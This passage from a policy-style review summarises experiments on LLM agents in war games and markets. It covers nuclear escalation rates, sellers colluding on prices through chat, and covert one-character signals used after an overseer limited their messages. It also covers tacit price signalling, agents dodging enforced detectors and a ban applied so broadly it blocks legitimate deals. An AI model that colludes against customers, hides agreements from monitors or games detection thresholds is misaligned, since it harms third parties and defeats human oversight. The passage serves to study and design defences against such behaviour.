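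Evidence about models matters most for designing a communication line between AI agents, but the same model behaves differently in different tests. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of Payne's deadline games. Jensen and colleagues tested it along with seven other models, and all eight recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers about escalation.

The difference between these figures is smaller than it looks, because one is per game and the other is per answer. The games averaged almost 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would contain at least one. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could cause serious trouble even if nearly all of them were restrained.

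Models can also change their answer when only the order of the options changes. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times and reordered the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Payne ran each pairing only once in each crisis, so some of the differences between his models may be due to chance. Similarly, an agent on a crisis line that accepts an "accident" message in one test might reject an identical message in a real crisis.

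Both 2026 simulations used models that their developers have since replaced with stronger ones, and cast them as heads of state or as players in an abstract game. An agent that protects a government network would have different instructions, a narrower job and limits on what it could do without approval. It might give less weight to prestige. It could also do things the simulated leaders could not, such as examine the logs before deciding whether a scan was hostile.

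Findings about channel design are more likely to carry over than the war rates. Whatever model an agent runs on, it can't use a message that arrives after its decision. Designers could test their own agent on the actual line, with planted accidents and hundreds of repeated runs, and record whether it reports its own accidents and accepts honest reports from the other side. They would need a stand-in for the rival agent, because a government is unlikely to lend its cyber-defence agent for testing.

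## Language-model agents that collude in markets

The simulated leaders had little to gain from a deal, but sellers in a market can gain a lot from one at their customers' expense. Language models playing sellers tried harder to raise prices together when they could chat, but many also tried when they could not exchange messages.

### Sellers that could talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had ten GPT-4.1 agents, five sellers and five buyers, trade an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to its buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round. The software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint between its bid and asking price.

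In ten sessions, each seller could also send the other sellers a message, which arrived in the next round. The prompt did not suggest using messages to collude. In another ten sessions, the sellers could not send messages. A second model read each seller's private reasoning, but not its messages, and found more attempts to coordinate among sellers that could communicate. Those sellers' asking prices also averaged more than $90 and moved closer together over time.

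| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| Total profit of the five sellers | $450.60 | $612.82 |
| Estimated trades, out of a possible 150 | 43 | 79 |

The last row is an estimate from the other two. Sellers that could talk earned about $2.80 more per lot but sold only about half as many lots, because buyers often refused their prices. The difference in profit may be due to chance, since the 95% range for profit without messages runs from $385 to $919.

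Collusion can do harm even when it earns the sellers nothing. Each trade creates $20 of value for the buyer and seller together, so 36 fewer trades would lose about $720 of value.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave private channels to agents that were supposed to cooperate with a larger group. The agents often planned to collude in text but then chose harmless actions, so an overseer who reads only the messages could overestimate the damage.

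The messages can be very simple. In another simulated auction, described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, one agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". An agent could make the same offer using a fixed form with a blank for a price.

### Messages of five characters

Agrawal and colleagues also ran sessions in which an overseer, itself a language model, scored the sellers' messages for collusion. If a score reached the maximum, the software limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some sellers still tried to collude, one by sending "wait" and others by sending a single "~" or "↓", which could mean keeping prices steady or lowering them. Five characters, even if limited to letters and spaces, can carry almost 24 bits, about eight times as much as one choice from the eight-message list for the two cyber-defence agents.

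The average trade price fell to $86.24, lower than in the sessions with no messages. Shorter messages are unlikely to be the whole reason, since removing messages completely lowered the price less. The sellers also knew that somebody was monitoring them and that they could lose their trading licences.

Neither this threat nor the limit on messages brought prices down when sellers were also under pressure from their employer. In some sessions, the chief executive sent each seller a note saying that management was tracking its average price and would decommission the seller if its margins were too low. In those sessions, the average trade price was $96.26 without the overseer and $96.16 with it. Sellers may have kept their prices high because of the note alone, without relying on each other.

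### Prices as offers and threats

Agents can also coordinate through prices alone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms, with no message channel. Each run lasted 300 periods. An agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but it did not know how demand depended on price. Garra (2026) describes this design in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and later repeated part of the experiment.

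The agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. How far above depended on the wording of the prompt. One version included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", while another included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. The first version led to higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist owning both firms would choose.

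The demand formula in the experiment shows how a price can serve as an offer or a punishment. The table gives each firm's profit in one period.

| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| A charges 1.93, B stays at 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.8 |
| Both charge 1.93, the monopoly price | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

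Firm A can propose a cartel by raising its price alone. A loses 10.5 for one period, but if Firm B follows, A earns 11.4 more than before in every later period. The offer is more credible than a cheap-talk message because A loses money if B ignores it.

Price cuts work as punishment. If A undercuts B, A gains 7.5 in that period. If both firms then charge the competitive price for just one period, A loses 11.4 compared with keeping the agreement. An agent that expects this response does better by keeping its price high.

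Fish and colleagues tested whether such expectations affected the GPT-4 agents. They restarted finished runs from an earlier period, replacing an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then chose significantly higher prices. Agents also tended to follow their rival's price changes, but only weakly. With the prompt that led to higher prices, an agent's next price moved by about a tenth of its rival's last change. Concern about a price war may therefore have affected prices more than actual retaliation did.

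Two cyber-defence agents could bargain in the same way without a crisis line. B's agent could stop probing one of A's networks for a day, see whether A's agent paused its own probing in return, and resume if it didn't. No limit on their messages would prevent this, so a restricted vocabulary cannot be a complete defence against collusion.

### Sellers that differ from each other

When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the prompt about protecting profits again led to higher prices, but the agents colluded less than GPT-4 had. Garra then tried three remedies, running each seven times per prompt. The table shows the results for the prompt about protecting profits, where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

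| Remedy | Average price on this scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that somebody is monitoring the market | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction of expected damages from profits | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The deduction grew as a firm's overcharges accumulated and as detection became more likely. The agents had no information about the deduction except that high prices earned them less. The third seller had the largest effect, although it did not try to undercut anybody, and part of that effect is ordinary competition.

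Differences between sellers can also weaken a cartel. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of agents on a DeepSeek reasoning model, again without messages, for up to 1,000 periods.

| Pair | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient, both see the other's prices | 22% |
| One cares only about the current period | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% |
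| One is a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2% to 8% |
| One runs on a smaller model | 21% |

A seller can cheat on a cartel more easily when its rival can't see its price cuts. Suppose a seller that notices a price cut charges the competitive price forever afterwards. With the profits in the earlier example, a cartel can hold the monopoly price if the chance of each period being followed by another is at least about 40%. If a seller notices only half of its rival's price cuts, the required chance rises to about 56%.

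This may give governments some protection, because much of what cyber-defence agents do is hidden. B's agent cannot easily check whether A's agent has kept a promise not to report B's intrusions. But a message channel could supply that information, as sales reports can for a cartel. A short vocabulary could therefore do more to prevent collusion between agents whose actions are secret than between sellers whose prices are public.

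Adding sellers weakened the cartel, but apparently by less than the published figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report that four sellers charged 11% more than the competitive price and five charged 3% more, but both figures use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. With the same demand formula, the competitive price for four sellers is only 1.33, so their average price of 1.63 was about 23% above it, as large a markup as two sellers achieved. However, the monopoly price also rises with the number of sellers. Two sellers' average price was 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while four sellers' was 42%.

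Differences between the agents also reduced collusion less with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents raised prices by 57%, and still raised them by 42% when they had unequal access to price data.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether sellers collude less when they buy their agents from different developers. Each market had four sellers running low-cost models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. When all the sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing.

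On average, mixing models made no significant difference. In markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone. In markets with one seller of each kind, they captured only 2%. Gemini sellers opened at a high price of 3.00 in every run, which helped keep prices up in mixed markets, though rivals that settled slightly below them earned more. Governments therefore can't assume that two agents won't collude just because different companies built them.

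### Limiting message formats

Idowu and colleagues propose limiting agents to task-relevant message formats, but they did not test this, and there is little direct evidence for it. One of the three works they cite in support, by Calvano and colleagues, studied pricing programs that learned to collude without exchanging messages, which is a reason to doubt that limiting messages is enough.

The best support for restricting vocabularies comes from laboratory experiments, in which people limited to fixed messages colluded less than people who could chat. However, spectrum bidders and airlines found other signals when regulators restricted their vocabularies. The closest test with language models used a five-character limit, but combined it with monitoring and a threat.

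A better test would repeat the double auction without the overseer, comparing free text, a closed list of messages, and no messages. If prices with the closed list stayed close to prices with no messages, the restricted format would account for much of the reduction in collusion.

Designers would also have to decide what counts as relevant to the task. Sellers may have an honest reason to discuss prices, and navies need to exchange times and places, but a side deal requires the same details. Even if each message had only one valid form, agents might hide an agreement in their choice of messages or make an offer too vague for an overseer to recognize.

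Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents delayed or incomplete information about each other and changing their identities regularly. The experiments with unequal price data support the first idea, which could also disrupt silent collusion. But neither measure would suit a crisis line, where an agent needs to know immediately what its rival is doing and which state it represents.

### Rules with penalties

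An overseer can also penalize the results of collusion instead of restricting messages. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could not communicate, but they could collude by dividing the market so that each made mostly one product. Each firm was an agent running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms used either the same model or different ones.

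One group of firms had no rules against collusion. A second had a written ban in the prompt. A third faced a public set of rules that software enforced:

1. In every round, a detector checked the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion, such as each firm specializing in one product.
2. A firm that broke the rules first received a warning.
3. If the pattern continued, the firm paid a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.
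4. As a last resort, the software suspended the firm from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits against their fines. Before each round, they also received a notice about their status and how to improve it. The table shows the results of 90 runs under each condition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
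| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Reading the rules was not enough to make the firms obey them. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had no penalty or other intervention. The agents seem to have needed repeated fines before they changed their behaviour.

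The size of the improvement is uncertain because the detector and the final score used the same two measures, specialization and market concentration. Agents may have learned to avoid the patterns that triggered fines while still competing less than they should. Lower profits suggest they did compete more, but the fines may explain part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to get around fixed thresholds, and they leave the study of agents that can talk to each other for later research.

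Written bans had inconsistent effects. With the ban, the average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini pairs but fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok pairs. Yet when Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. The two experiments used different markets and instructions, so a ban that works in one test may fail in another. Agents can also apply a ban too broadly. By pricing close to cost, sellers give up ordinary profits, and a cyber-defence agent that interpreted a ban on deals equally broadly might refuse a legitimate pause.

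To deter collusion, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least as large as the gain. If a pact is worth 10 points a week to an agent and the overseer has a one-in-five chance of detecting it each week, the penalty must be at least 50 points. In the market experiment, the detector could use public data. A government would need other evidence. For example, it could plant harmless intrusions that look like the rival's work and count how many its own agent reports.

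Idowu and colleagues suggest improving detection by offering immunity to the first agent that reveals a pact. A closed list of messages could include one for reporting pacts, addressed only to the overseer. The researchers warn that agents might make false reports or take turns colluding and confessing. Developers could also escape penalties by replacing a punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

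Two governments would also have to agree on which pacts between agents to punish. Each has a reason to punish an agent that betrays it, but both may be unwilling to punish agents whose pact harms only a third state.
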